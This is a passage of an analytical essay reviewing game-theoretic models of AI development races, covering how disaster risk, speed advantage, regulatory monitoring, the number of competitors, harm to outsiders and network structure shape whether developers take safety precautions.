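Now stretch the race to a million rounds. The prize is worth a hundredth of a point per round, and developers live off the market. With the other numbers unchanged, two safe developers get 1 each. A safe developer gets 1.8 against an unsafe one, which itself gets (1 − p_r) × 1.2. Two unsafe developers get (1 − p_r) × 1.5 each. Universal safety pays better when

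p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)),

which is 0.33 once more. The speed advantage is missing from this formula, because two developers of equal speed split the market in half however fast they both go. The detection probability is in it, because unsafe work earns nothing when it comes to light.

Monitoring has an even larger effect on what spreads. Safe work scores 1 + 1.8 against the two kinds of rival and unsafe work scores (1 − p_r) × 2.7, so safe work is risk-dominant at any level of risk, even zero. If the disaster risk is 0.2, the payoffs are these:

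| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | 0.96 | 1.2 |

A developer does better by taking precautions whether or not its rival does, but when both take them, each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 1.2 each would get if both skipped them. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking precautions is the equivalent of defecting. A safe developer gains when its rival's unsafe work is discovered, because it then has the market to itself. Most of that gain is the rival's loss, so it doesn't raise their combined payoff.

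Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should promote risk-taking in this part of the long race, and they suggest monitoring less. With no monitoring and a disaster risk of 0.2, developers would drift to unsafe work and earn 1.6 each. A regulator could also end the conflict by monitoring more. At p_fo = 0.75, two unsafe developers would earn less than two safe ones at any level of risk, so choosing safe work would no longer be too cautious. But each developer would still earn 1, because more monitoring only reduces the earnings from unsafe work.

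How far to trust this advice depends on how much safety precautions cost. In the example, they cost a safe developer half of its market share. If they cost less than a quarter of it, two safe developers would earn more than two unsafe ones at every level of risk, given the same monitoring, so there would be no case for encouraging risk-taking. The model also counts only the developers' earnings, so the advice suits only products that can't hurt anyone else, which excludes most AI products.

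In this example, universal safety gives a higher payoff above a risk of one third whatever the length of the race, so only the developers' behaviour depends on length. At a risk of 0.6, safe work becomes risk-dominant in races longer than about 2,300 rounds, when the prize per round has fallen to roughly the value of the market. At a risk of 0.2, it becomes risk-dominant only at about 20,000 rounds. A race of 10,000 rounds is therefore long if the technology is dangerous but still short if it is milder.

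### Answering a careless rival in kind

In many repeated games, players who cooperate first and then copy their opponent's last move do very well, because their threat to retaliate deters defection. The threat works in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma because the gain from defecting once is small compared with the losses over the many rounds of mutual punishment that follow. Conditional safety, the equivalent strategy for developers, might be expected to protect them in the same way.

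In a short race, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter unsafe development. A conditionally safe developer loses half a step to an unsafe rival in the first round. From then on both move at full speed, so the gap never closes and the rival takes the whole prize. In the 100-round example, the unsafe developer gets 60.6 per round against a conditionally safe opponent and 60.5 against an always-safe one, so retaliation does not reduce its payoff. The retaliator gets 1.5, slightly less than the 1.8 it would have got by staying safe. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a follow-up to the basic model, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) state that adding a conditional strategy does not make short races safer. They take this as a reason to study rewards and punishments.

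Conditional safety is more useful in a long race, where there is no decisive prize to lose, and it helps most when monitoring is weak. With p_fo = 0 and the other numbers as before, always-safe developers are risk-dominant over unsafe ones only if the disaster risk is above 0.64, or above 0.80 at s = 3. For conditionally safe developers the threshold is 0.25 at any speed, because they lose ground to an unsafe rival for only one round. Everyone earns more from universal safety than from universal unsafe work when the risk is above 0.5. At a risk of 0.6, always-safe developers would therefore lose out to unsafe ones, but conditionally safe developers would not, and everyone earns more as a result. At a risk of 0.4, the threat of retaliation still keeps developers working safely, although unsafe work would have paid them better.

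When monitoring is strong, retaliating against an unsafe rival puts a developer at a disadvantage. If unsafe work is found out half the time (p_fo = 0.5), always-safe developers win out at any level of risk, but conditionally safe ones do so only when the risk is above 0.17. A developer that stays safe keeps taking the market whenever its rival's unsafe work is found out, while one that retaliates also sells unsafe products and loses sales when they are found out.

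Oddly, the model includes no risk of disaster in a retaliator's payoff against an unsafe rival, even though the retaliator skips precautions in every round but the first. The follow-up paper ties the risk to the precautions that the *winner* has skipped, which explains the omission but is hard to justify in a long race, where a company can have an accident years before anyone wins. If the retaliator ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold without monitoring would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, exactly the level at which universal safety becomes worthwhile. Conditional safety would still help at a risk of 0.6, and it would no longer make developers too cautious at 0.4.

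The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same feature. Fernández Domingos and Han find that, with a maximum risk of 0.9, conditional safety is the only equilibrium strategy, because a player that deliberately loses by staying half a step behind an unsafe rival never faces the risk that comes with winning.

They also add a strategy that the basic model lacks, in which a player skips precautions in the first round and then copies its opponent. Against an always-safe opponent, this player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize with almost no risk, so always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the risk levels they consider. The same strategy would work in the 100-round race. A developer that skipped precautions once would run a hundredth of the full disaster risk, less than 1 percent even at p_r = 0.9, and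 would roughly double its income against an always-safe rival. The compliance zone is therefore less secure than it looks, because always-safe developers do well there against rivals who always skip precautions but have no defence against one who skips them once.

### How much the zones depend on the assumptions

The most important modeling choice Han and colleagues make is to average a developer's earnings over the rounds it needs to finish. Two unsafe developers share the same 10,000 as two safe ones, but they finish in 67 rounds, so it is worth one and a half times as much per round. That bonus for finishing early is the only reason the short race has an innovation zone. If developers care about total earnings instead, each developer in either pair makes 5,100 in the example when no disaster strikes, and the safe pair does better if there is any risk of one.

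If the market is left out, the thresholds for total earnings are 0 for universal safety to earn more, 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma to become a coordination game, and 0.67 for safe work to spread. None depends on s. The laboratory game is similar because it scores players by their totals, so its threshold for universal safety is only 13 percent. In that game, safe work becomes a best response to an always-safe opponent at a risk of 0.515.

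Scoring by the round makes sense for a company that starts its next product as soon as it finishes one, because it can use the time it saves. It also makes sense if people gain a lot from having the technology sooner. It makes much less sense for a prize that comes only once, as many people expect of artificial general intelligence. In that kind of race, the model gives little support to the warning that safety rules might destroy value, and the case for regulation begins at much lower levels of risk.

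Han and colleagues also assume that a developer can gain speed only by cutting corners. In practice, a lab can also buy more chips or hire more people. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which labs divide resources between safety and speed, and splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. The trade-off remains in this model, but it is a matter of degree, so a lab can devote a smaller share of its resources to safety without ever deciding to be unsafe.

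Equal resources are a stronger assumption. Suppose Lab A has better chips and works at a speed of 1.2 with precautions and 1.8 without, while Lab B still works at 1 or 1.5. The disaster risk is 0.6 and the race is short. If both labs take precautions, A wins, so B gains by skipping them and overtaking. A's best response is to skip them too, which earns it 72 per round instead of nothing. B then can't win whatever it does, and with a 0.5 chance of detection, its small market earnings are higher if it goes back to taking precautions. Once it does, A also does better with precautions, earning 120 per round instead of 72, and both labs are back where they started. No pair of choices is stable, so neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the coordination game describes the situation.

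The dilemma in the basic model depends on the developers being close rivals. If A's safe speed were above 1.5, B could never overtake it, so A could take every precaution without losing the prize.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives one country a head start and also drops the assumption that the faster side always wins. If both sides pause, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

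where Δ is the size of its lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. Racing against a rival that pauses gives a boost, which the paper sets at 0.15 on the same scale as the lead. If the boost simply adds to the lead, a country that races against an equally advanced rival that pauses wins 54 percent of the time when σ is 1, and 82 percent when σ is 0.1. In the basic model that figure is 100 percent for even the smallest advantage in speed, which exaggerates the temptation to skip precautions whenever luck plays a large part.

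The model's assumption that safe work never fails matters less. If safe developers suffer a disaster 10 percent of the time, the dilemma zone at s = 1.5 runs from 0.40 to 0.80 instead of 0.33 to 0.78. The general pattern remains, but a regulator would need to know how much precautions reduce the risk as well as how dangerous it is to go without them.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that Han and Lenaerts co-wrote, criticises existing race models for assuming that the winner takes everything, when open-source and commercial AI models can coexist and serve different users. If the loser in the basic model received a quarter of the prize when the winner finished, the upper edge of the dilemma zone at s = 1.5 would drop from 0.78 to 0.53, because a careful developer would lose less by coming second. The review also objects that the models ignore users, whose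 trust could slow or speed up a race and whose reaction to a scandal could change what developers gain by taking risks.

Monitoring has no effect in a short race because the model also assumes that a developer caught working unsafely can still win the full prize. In the 100-round example, inspectors catch an unsafe developer in about 33 of its 67 rounds, but it still collects the full prize at the end. Han and colleagues tried a harsher version in which a developer caught once loses its market earnings in all later rounds too. The result for short races was the same because the developer could still win the prize. A regulator that could disqualify the winner would make the race very different, but the basic model doesn't include one.

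### What a regulator would have to know

In a short race, a mistake about either the disaster risk or the speed advantage can lead regulators to choose the wrong policy. Suppose the risk is 0.4. If skipping precautions makes developers 50 percent faster, the race is in the dilemma zone, and a safety rule raises each developer's earnings from 45.9 to 51. If it makes them twice as fast, the race is in the innovation zone, and the same rule cuts their earnings from 60.9 to 51. Few regulators could tell whether safety work adds half to a lab's development time or doubles it, and labs have a stake in which estimate regulators accept.

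In a long race, the regulator instead needs to know the cost of precautions and the chance of detection, so it first has to decide which kind of race it faces. In an article for The Conversation, members of the team distinguished "AI sprints" from "AI marathons" and urged regulators to find out how long different races will last. They advised giving priority to those that will end soonest.

The athletic terms are a little misleading, because the model doesn't measure calendar time. A race is short when the prize per round is much larger than what developers earn from the market in that round. A ten-year race for control of a whole industry can therefore count as short, while a six-month race for a small improvement counts as long. A race can also change from long to short partway through if developers come to believe that the prize is bigger than they had thought. A regulator therefore has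 to estimate the value of winning as well as the date, and companies and governments disagree about the value at least as much as they do about the date.

Han and colleagues say that it isn't crucial to know exactly when the breakthrough will come, only whether it will be early or late. That helps with very short or very long races, but less with those in between, where the boundary between short and long moves with the disaster risk, from about 2,300 rounds to about 20,000 in the example.

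Han and colleagues give several reasons why even the rough time-scale is hard to know. Experts' forecasts vary widely between fields and regions. The length of the race may depend on how developers behave, since repeated discoveries of unsafe work or a loss of public trust could delay everyone. Talk about how close the goal is might also change the pace. And a goal such as artificial general intelligence may require solving several problems, each with its own race and time-scale, so a single policy would be wrong for some of them.

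Chance adds to the difficulty. In their follow-up paper, Han and colleagues give each round a fixed probability of being the last. If that probability is 1 percent, the race lasts 100 rounds on average, but about one race in ten ends within 10 rounds, and 13 percent last more than 200. A regulator that knew the average exactly could still find that the race had ended before its rule took effect.

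## More competitors, and harm that falls on others

In the basic model developers race in pairs, but a real race may have five or ten entrants. In an appendix, Han and colleagues let N developers race at once, drawn at random from the population of 100. The prize and the copying work as before.

### One careless developer is enough

In a short race, developers as a group still do better by being safe when the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/s, however many of them there are. Each gets 1/N of the prize whether all are safe or all are unsafe, so N cancels out. The risk above which safe work spreads does depend on N:

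p_r > 1 − 1/(s × N × H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

This comes from the same risk-dominance test that gave 1 − 1/(3s) for two developers, except that the payoffs are now summed over every possible mix of safe and unsafe developers in a group. A safe developer gets a share of the prize, 1/N, only when everyone is safe. An unsafe developer gets a share in every mix, taking the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there is one other, a third if there are two others, and so on. These shares add up to H_N.

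The table gives the thresholds at s = 1.5. The middle column, 1 − 1/(sN), follows from the same payoffs and marks the point where the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

| Developers in the race | All do better if all are safe, above | Safe work is the best response to safe rivals, above | Safe work spreads, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
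| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The dilemma zone grows because one careless developer is enough to deprive all the others of the prize. If five developers are all safe, each gets a fifth of it. If one of them skips precautions, it takes the whole prize, and the other four get nothing in return for their precautions. A larger group is also more likely to include a careless developer. If one developer in ten skips precautions, a safe developer with a single rival loses the prize 10 percent of the time. With four rivals this rises to 34 percent, and with nine to 61 percent.

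With more competitors, a larger share of developers must work safely before safe work earns more than unsafe work. At a disaster risk of 0.9, that share is about 18 percent in two-developer races and 87 percent in five-developer races. Conditional safety doesn't help, because conditionally safe developers drop their precautions once anyone else in their group has skipped theirs, so one careless developer makes all of them unsafe.

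By Han and colleagues' own formula, the compliance zone shrinks as the number of developers, N, grows, but it doesn't disappear as they write. Still, with ten developers, caution could spread only if a careless developer were almost certain to be ruined.

Much of this depends on the rule that the fastest developer always wins. If skipping precautions made a developer only 1.5 times as likely to win as each rival, its chance against four safe rivals would rise from 20 percent to 27 percent instead of to 100 percent. The temptation would still grow with the number of rivals, but far more slowly.

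In a long race, extra developers cause a different problem, because they share a market of fixed size while each pays the full cost of precautions. Without monitoring, developers earn more if all of them take precautions than if none do only when the disaster risk is above Nc/b. At b = 6 and c = 1, that threshold is 0.33 for two developers and 0.83 for five, and six developers who all took precautions would earn nothing. However, conditionally safe developers outcompete unsafe ones once the risk is above 0.17, regardless of how many developers there are. Han and colleagues see a larger zone in which a regulator should encourage risk-taking. One could equally say that the market is overcrowded, since five developers are each paying for precautions out of earnings that barely cover them.

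### What rivals know about each other

In an older model, too, more teams usually mean more danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) assumes that teams work out their best responses instead of copying one another. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first AI.

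The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which leaves every team with 0. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues defend this odd assumption by pointing out that AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. The cut does harm only if that team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. With more teams, each has less reason to worry about the danger of its own work, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. In equilibrium, every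 team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety.

The next table shows the probability that the race ends in disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The two-team race is much more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. The team in second place then knows how much safety it must give up to overtake the leader, so the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. Teams that don't know how they compare can't tell whether the race is this close.

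Both findings have exceptions. If enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than capability, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger once capability matters enough. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

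The harm here comes from knowledge about capability, so the result gives no reason to hide safety practices, which inspectors look for in the model of Han and colleagues. But it would be a reason to worry about an inspection scheme that also revealed to every lab how close its rivals were to finishing.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries. In the table's worst case for ignorant teams, there are five teams and a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would reduce that chance to 20 percent.

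### Sharing out the same resources

In both models, a new competitor brings its own resources. Breaking up a large company instead divides the same chips and researchers among more firms. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study this case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using the model that Gan cites. The firms shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

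They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative; below it, firms expect to gain. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had stayed out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In *The Suicide Region*, Tan similarly asks why the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could be a global catastrophe.

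The effect of limiting computing power depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom below that size and raises it above. A limit on chips could raise that risk in a market with two firms and lower it in one with ten. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms because each then has room to work on safety as well as speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

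Gan finds that adding labs usually makes each one race harder, even when each lab's computing power stays fixed, but this doesn't hold in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a contest in which everyone may perish if unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and further entrants make the players less reckless. This is probably because, with many equal players, each expects only a small share of the prize and so gives up less by holding back. Even in this model, though, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last.

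### When a disaster also ruins the careful rival

Han and colleagues also try a version of the model in which a safe developer loses a fraction γ of its earnings when its rival has a disaster. At γ = 0 the disaster harms only the developer that has it, as before, and at γ = 1 the safe developer loses all its earnings too.

If a disaster also harms the safe developer, a short race hardly changes, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival already earned almost nothing. In the 100-round example with a disaster risk of 0.6, its average payoff per round falls from 1.8 to 0.7, while the unsafe developer still gets 60.5. The thresholds stay the same, both for two developers and for N.

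In a long race, sharing the harm makes careless work spread more easily. A safe developer now loses its market income when its rival has an accident, while the rival is no worse off than before, so imitators have less reason to copy the safe one. Without monitoring, and with the other numbers from the two-developer example, always-safe developers win out above a risk of 0.64 if harm is not shared, but only above 0.74 at γ = 1. For conditionally safe developers, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5, as it would if they ran the same risk as their rivals.

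Han and colleagues welcome this as room for more beneficial innovation. Their view is reasonable for conditionally safe developers, who had been too cautious. But always-safe developers now lose between 0.64 and 0.74, even though everyone would have earned more in that range if these developers had won.

The variant also leaves out part of what sharing a disaster would mean. When two developers are both unsafe, each still faces only the single risk p_r, as if it couldn't suffer from the other's accident. This makes sense if only the winner's system can cause a disaster, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If every careless developer could independently ruin the whole group, N of them would all have to escape disaster, with probability (1 − p_r)^N. In a short race, universal safety would then pay better when

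p_r > 1 − 1/s^(1/N).

At s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.18 for two developers and 0.08 for five, instead of 0.33 for both. Unsafe work would still spread at risks up to 0.71 with two developers and 0.88 with five, so more competitors would widen the dilemma zone at both ends.

### Harm and benefit outside the race

Han and colleagues mention that a setback could affect society as a whole, but even at γ = 1 they count only the losses of other developers. A race can therefore be in the innovation zone even if it greatly harms people outside it.

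A small addition to the short-race model shows how much this matters. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders ℓ times what a safe developer gets from the prize, with both amounts measured per round. Count a safe developer's share of the prize as 1. If everyone is safe, total welfare per developer is 1. If everyone skips precautions, it is (1 − p_r)s − p_r × ℓ. Universal safety is therefore better for developers and outsiders together when

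p_r > (s − 1)/(s + ℓ).

With no outside loss and s = 1.5, this gives the same threshold as before, 0.33. If outsiders lose as much as a safe developer gets, the threshold falls to 0.20, and at ℓ = 10 it falls to 0.04. The upper edge of the dilemma zone doesn't move, because outsiders' losses don't reduce any developer's earnings. At ℓ = 10 the zone therefore runs from 0.04 to 0.78 with two developers, and from 0.04 to 0.94 with five.

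In the 100-round example with a disaster risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers each got 61.2 per round, and two safe ones each got 51. A safe developer's share of the prize is 50 per round, so at ℓ = 10 a disaster does 500 of harm to outsiders, or 100 on average at that risk. Subtracting this harm turns each unsafe developer's 61.2 into a net loss of about 39. A rule requiring safety would lower each developer's own payoff by about 10, but would produce a net gain of about 90 per developer once harm to outsiders is counted.

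An outside loss ten times a developer's winnings is modest for a serious accident. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of economic output per head. For a country of 300 million people, that is $30 trillion. If a safe developer could expect $1 trillion from the prize, an accident that exposed the whole country to this risk would cause an outside loss about 30 times those winnings (ℓ ≈ 30), and universal safety would be better at any disaster risk above 2 percent.

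Making developers pay for the harm would bring their interests closer to everyone else's, but competition would still discourage safe work at some levels of risk. If two developers each had to pay the full outside loss at ℓ = 10, safe work would spread once the risk exceeded 0.14, rather than 0.78. At risks between 0.04 and 0.14, they would still skip precautions to take the prize from each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, likewise find that competition can make firms release products too early even when the timing that maximised their joint profit would also suit society. They find this more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

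Benefits to outsiders, by contrast, raise the threshold. If the technology is worth ten times as much to its users as the prize is to developers, and a disaster destroys this benefit along with the developers' earnings, the threshold at ℓ = 10 rises from 0.04 to 0.21. Benefits of this kind can never raise it above the original 0.33, however large they are, because they have the same effect as a bigger prize. The threshold can exceed 0.33 if the benefits survive a disaster. For example, if patients keep a new drug after the company whose AI discovered it has collapsed, benefits of the same size would put the threshold at 0.48, and speed would be worth the risk in more races.

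The advice to leave low-risk races alone is therefore safest where the developer bears most of the harm from a failure, or where the public gains much from getting the product sooner. A race to build a better chess program and a race to build a model that can design viruses might have the same speed advantage and the same 10 percent risk of disaster. Both are in the innovation zone if we leave out harm to outsiders, but counting that harm almost certainly puts the virus race in the dilemma zone.

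## How the network of rivals changes the need for regulation

In the models so far, every developer was equally likely to compete with every other, but in reality some developers have many more rivals than others. A company that makes software for reading X-rays may have three rivals, while a company that sells a general-purpose model competes with search engines, coding tools and translation services. Cimpeanu and colleagues kept the payoffs of the basic model and changed only who competes with whom. In the version of their study published in Scientific Reports in 2022, they conclude that a race needs less regulation when a few developers have very many rivals and most have only a few.

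### Four ways to arrange the rivals

Some game-theoretic models represent the industry as a network. Linked developers race against each other, and either may copy the other.

| Structure | Developers | Rivals per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 100 | All 99 others |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 each, as on a 32 × 32 board whose edges join up |
| Barabási–Albert network | 1,000 | 4 on average, very unequal |
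| Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin (DMS) network | 1,000 | 4 on average, very unequal, with many triangles |

The Barabási–Albert and DMS networks are scale-free, which means most developers have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. Both networks grow one developer at a time. In a Barabási–Albert network, the newcomer links to two existing developers and is more likely to choose those that already have many links. In a DMS network, the newcomer picks an existing link at random and links to the developers at both ends. This also favours developers with many links, and it creates a triangle, so two rivals of the same developer often compete with each other too. In either network, about half of the 1,000 developers have only two rivals, and about 14 have 20 or more.

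Each simulation starts with every developer randomly assigned to be always safe or always unsafe. Every developer then races each of its neighbours, and its success is the sum of its payoffs from those races. A randomly chosen developer compares itself with a random neighbour and copies it with the probability given by the basic model's formula. Cimpeanu and colleagues set β at 1, so in a short race a developer nearly always copies a more successful neighbour. They repeated this step until each developer had had an average of 10,000 chances to switch in the scale-free networks, or 1,000 in the other two structures, and then measured what share were unsafe.

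The simulations of short races, which last 100 rounds, covered 357 combinations of speed advantage (from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25) and disaster risk (from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05). The simulations of long races, which last a million rounds, used a fixed speed advantage of 1.5 and varied the disaster risk and the detection probability, both in steps of 0.05. Each result for a scale-free network is an average of 250 runs, 25 on each of ten networks.

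The random start differs from the basic model, in which a single newcomer's behaviour has to spread through a population that all behaves alike. The difference hardly matters in a complete graph, because the test for risk dominance also assumes an even mix, and simulations on that graph reproduce the zones of the basic model. It matters more on a network, where the results show what happens to an industry in which half the developers are already careful, but not whether care could start to spread in an industry where nobody practises it.

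### Where the dilemma zone shrinks

On the square lattice, developers behave almost exactly as they do when everyone competes with everyone. The exception is that in short races, a little safe work survives near the upper edge of the dilemma zone, where none survives if everyone competes. The results are nearly the same on lattices where each developer has eight neighbours. Having only a few local rivals therefore changes little as long as everyone has the same number.

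In short races on scale-free networks, safe development becomes common at risks well below the dilemma zone's old upper edge. This makes the zone much smaller, but near its lower edge developers still skip precautions, and a regulator would still have to step in. The DMS networks, which have many triangles, supported safe development better than the Barabási–Albert ones, most clearly at risks of 0.5 and 0.65.

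In the basic model, developers in long races could be too cautious for their own collective good. This problem nearly disappears in scale-free networks, because unsafe work spreads across most of the range of risks where it gives everyone a higher payoff. But some unsafe work also persists at risks where universal safety would give a higher payoff. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe this as rare but count it as a drawback.

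These results are presented as colour maps and curves, without new formulas for the boundaries of the zones. So even a regulator who knew the exact risk and speed advantage would have to simulate the particular network to learn whether it could safely leave the race unregulated. Cimpeanu and colleagues advise regulating when a race is short or its length is unknown.

### How a hub changes its neighbours

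The explanation comes from older work on cooperation. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* used almost the same set-up, with 1,000 players and an average of four links each, to study games in which players give something up to create a benefit that others share. Cooperators took over scale-free networks at levels of benefit where they failed on regular ones. Results fell in between on networks where links were distributed less unequally than in scale-free ones.

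The basic model's payoffs show how this works in an AI race. In the 100-round example with a disaster risk of 0.6, a safe developer got 51 per round against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer got 60.5 against a safe rival and 30.6 against an unsafe one. A hub with 20 rivals earns 20 times these amounts. The table gives the hub's income when all its rivals make the opposite choice, and then after they have all copied it. The long race has a disaster risk of 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.6.

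| Race | Hub's strategy | Income before neighbours copy it | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Unsafe | 1,210 | 612 |
| Short | Safe | 36 | 1,020 |
| Long | Unsafe | 17.6 | 23.2 |
| Long | Safe | 40.8 | 20.1 |

In the short race, an unsafe hub does extremely well at first. Its high payoff leads its neighbours to copy it, which halves that payoff because the hub now shares every prize with an equally fast rival. A safe hub gains when its neighbours copy it, because those that switch to safe development no longer beat it to the prize.

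A safe hub whose 20 neighbours are all unsafe earns 36, less than they do, so it would soon copy one of them. In the simulations, however, about half of a hub's neighbours start out safe. A safe hub then earns 528, while an unsafe neighbour with four links and the same mix of rivals earns 182. The hub's neighbours therefore copy it, which raises its income towards 1,020. An unsafe hub in the same position starts at 911 but falls to 612 as its neighbours copy it. If the two hubs are rivals and compare incomes after these changes, the unsafe one copies the safe one.

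The order of events matters because if the two hubs had compared themselves with each other at the start, the safe one would have copied the unsafe one, since 911 is more than 528. This seldom happens in the model because small developers react to a hub much faster than hubs react to each other. A developer with two rivals, one of them the hub, compares itself with the hub half the time, while a hub with 20 rivals compares itself with any particular one of them one time in 20.

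Whether an unsafe hub earns more than a safe one also depends on their relative size. To earn more than a safe hub with 20 safe neighbours, an unsafe hub with unsafe neighbours needs 23 links at a risk of 0.4, 34 at 0.6 and 61 at 0.78. At the lowest of these risks, an unsafe hub can therefore earn more than its safe rivals even if it is only slightly larger, which is probably why scale-free networks improve safety so little near the lower edge of the dilemma zone. The triangles in DMS networks probably help because a hub's neighbours also race one another. Once two of them have copied a safe hub, each also earns a payoff of 51 from their own race, so they have less reason to copy an unsafe outsider.

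In the long race, the same process works against caution. A safe hub with unsafe neighbours takes their customers whenever their unsafe work comes to light, and it loses this income once they become safe. An unsafe hub gains when its neighbours copy it, because it then gets the whole market whenever inspectors catch a neighbour but not the hub. (The payoff matrix printed in the 2022 paper gives two unsafe developers a market income of (1 − p_fo)b/2 each. The paper's own text derives (1 − p_fo²)b/2, which agrees with the basic model. With the printed formula, the unsafe hub would end at 14.5 and hubs would not encourage unsafe work at all.)

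Hubs thus tend to move a population towards the strategy that gives the highest payoff when everyone follows it, which is safe work in one race and unsafe work in the other. But the payoff gaps are much smaller in long races, which may explain why unsafe work occurs there even when it is unwanted. At a risk of 0.3, developers get higher payoffs if they all work safely, and a safe hub with 20 safe neighbours gets 20.1. But an unsafe hub with 23 unsafe neighbours gets 20.7, so three extra links are enough to outweigh the advantage of safety. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that hubs in long races lean towards unsafe work whether or not it is best for developers as a whole.

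Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) studied the general pattern in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*. They found that when pairs of neighbours play a prisoner's dilemma on a network with hubs, the population behaves as if it were playing a coordination game, so cooperation sustains itself once it is common enough. If the same is true of AI races, safe hubs would keep the industry safe after a safety rule lapsed. A temporary rule might then be enough where the basic model implies that a permanent one is needed, though the simulations of the AI race don't test this.

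### Hubs have to be richer

The whole effect depends on adding up each developer's payoffs from all its races. Every link is a separate race with its own prize of 10,000, so a developer with 20 rivals competes for ten times as much in prizes as a developer with two. Its neighbours copy it because its total payoff is high, mainly as a result of taking part in so many races. Masuda criticises the older models for this in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, writing that well-connected players in them succeed "not owing to playing well but owing to the connectivity".

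When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's income by its number of links, the benefit of scale-free networks almost vanished. Developers behaved much as they did in the complete graph, and in one part of the long race they did more unwanted unsafe work than on either the complete graph or the lattice. A safe hub with safe neighbours averages 51 per race, the same as any other safe developer among safe rivals, while an unsafe developer with two safe rivals averages 60.5. If the hub compares itself with this unsafe developer, it almost certainly copies the unsafe behaviour. When incomes are not divided, the hub compares its total of 1,020 with the other developer's 121 and stays safe.

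Dividing payoffs by the number of links is an extreme correction, because it removes all the advantage of having more links. Masuda tried a gentler one, subtracting a fixed amount from each player's payoff for every link. In a network of 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average, two cooperators got 1 each from playing together. Once the deduction per link passed 0.24, players with many links earned less than players with few, and strategies began to spread from players with few links to the hubs instead of the reverse. At a deduction of 1, scale-free networks no longer helped cooperation. The deductions made no difference in networks where everyone had the same number of links, because everyone lost the same amount.

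A rough calculation suggests that link costs would more easily undermine the finding that long AI races hardly need intervention than the finding for short races. In the 100-round example, the safe hub that earns 528 at the start loses its lead over its unsafe neighbour with four links if each link costs about 22 per round, which is more than two fifths of what each of two safe developers earns from a race. In the long race, where most links bring in only about 1, a cost of 0.9 would remove an unsafe hub's lead. Companies usually have to pay for sales staff, local compliance or product changes when they enter another market, and in a business with thin margins these costs could easily use up most of what the market brings in.

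Paying for precautions only once might instead strengthen the hubs. In the race model, a safe developer pays for them again in every race, but a lab that tests a model once can sell it in 20 markets. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* found that cooperators did far better on networks when each split a single fixed cost among all its neighbours than when each paid the full cost for every neighbour. This change would hardly matter in the short race, where precautions cost very little. In the long race, a safe hub that paid once would earn 39.1 with 20 safe neighbours, well above the 23.2 of an unsafe hub with unsafe neighbours, so hubs would encourage caution in long races too.

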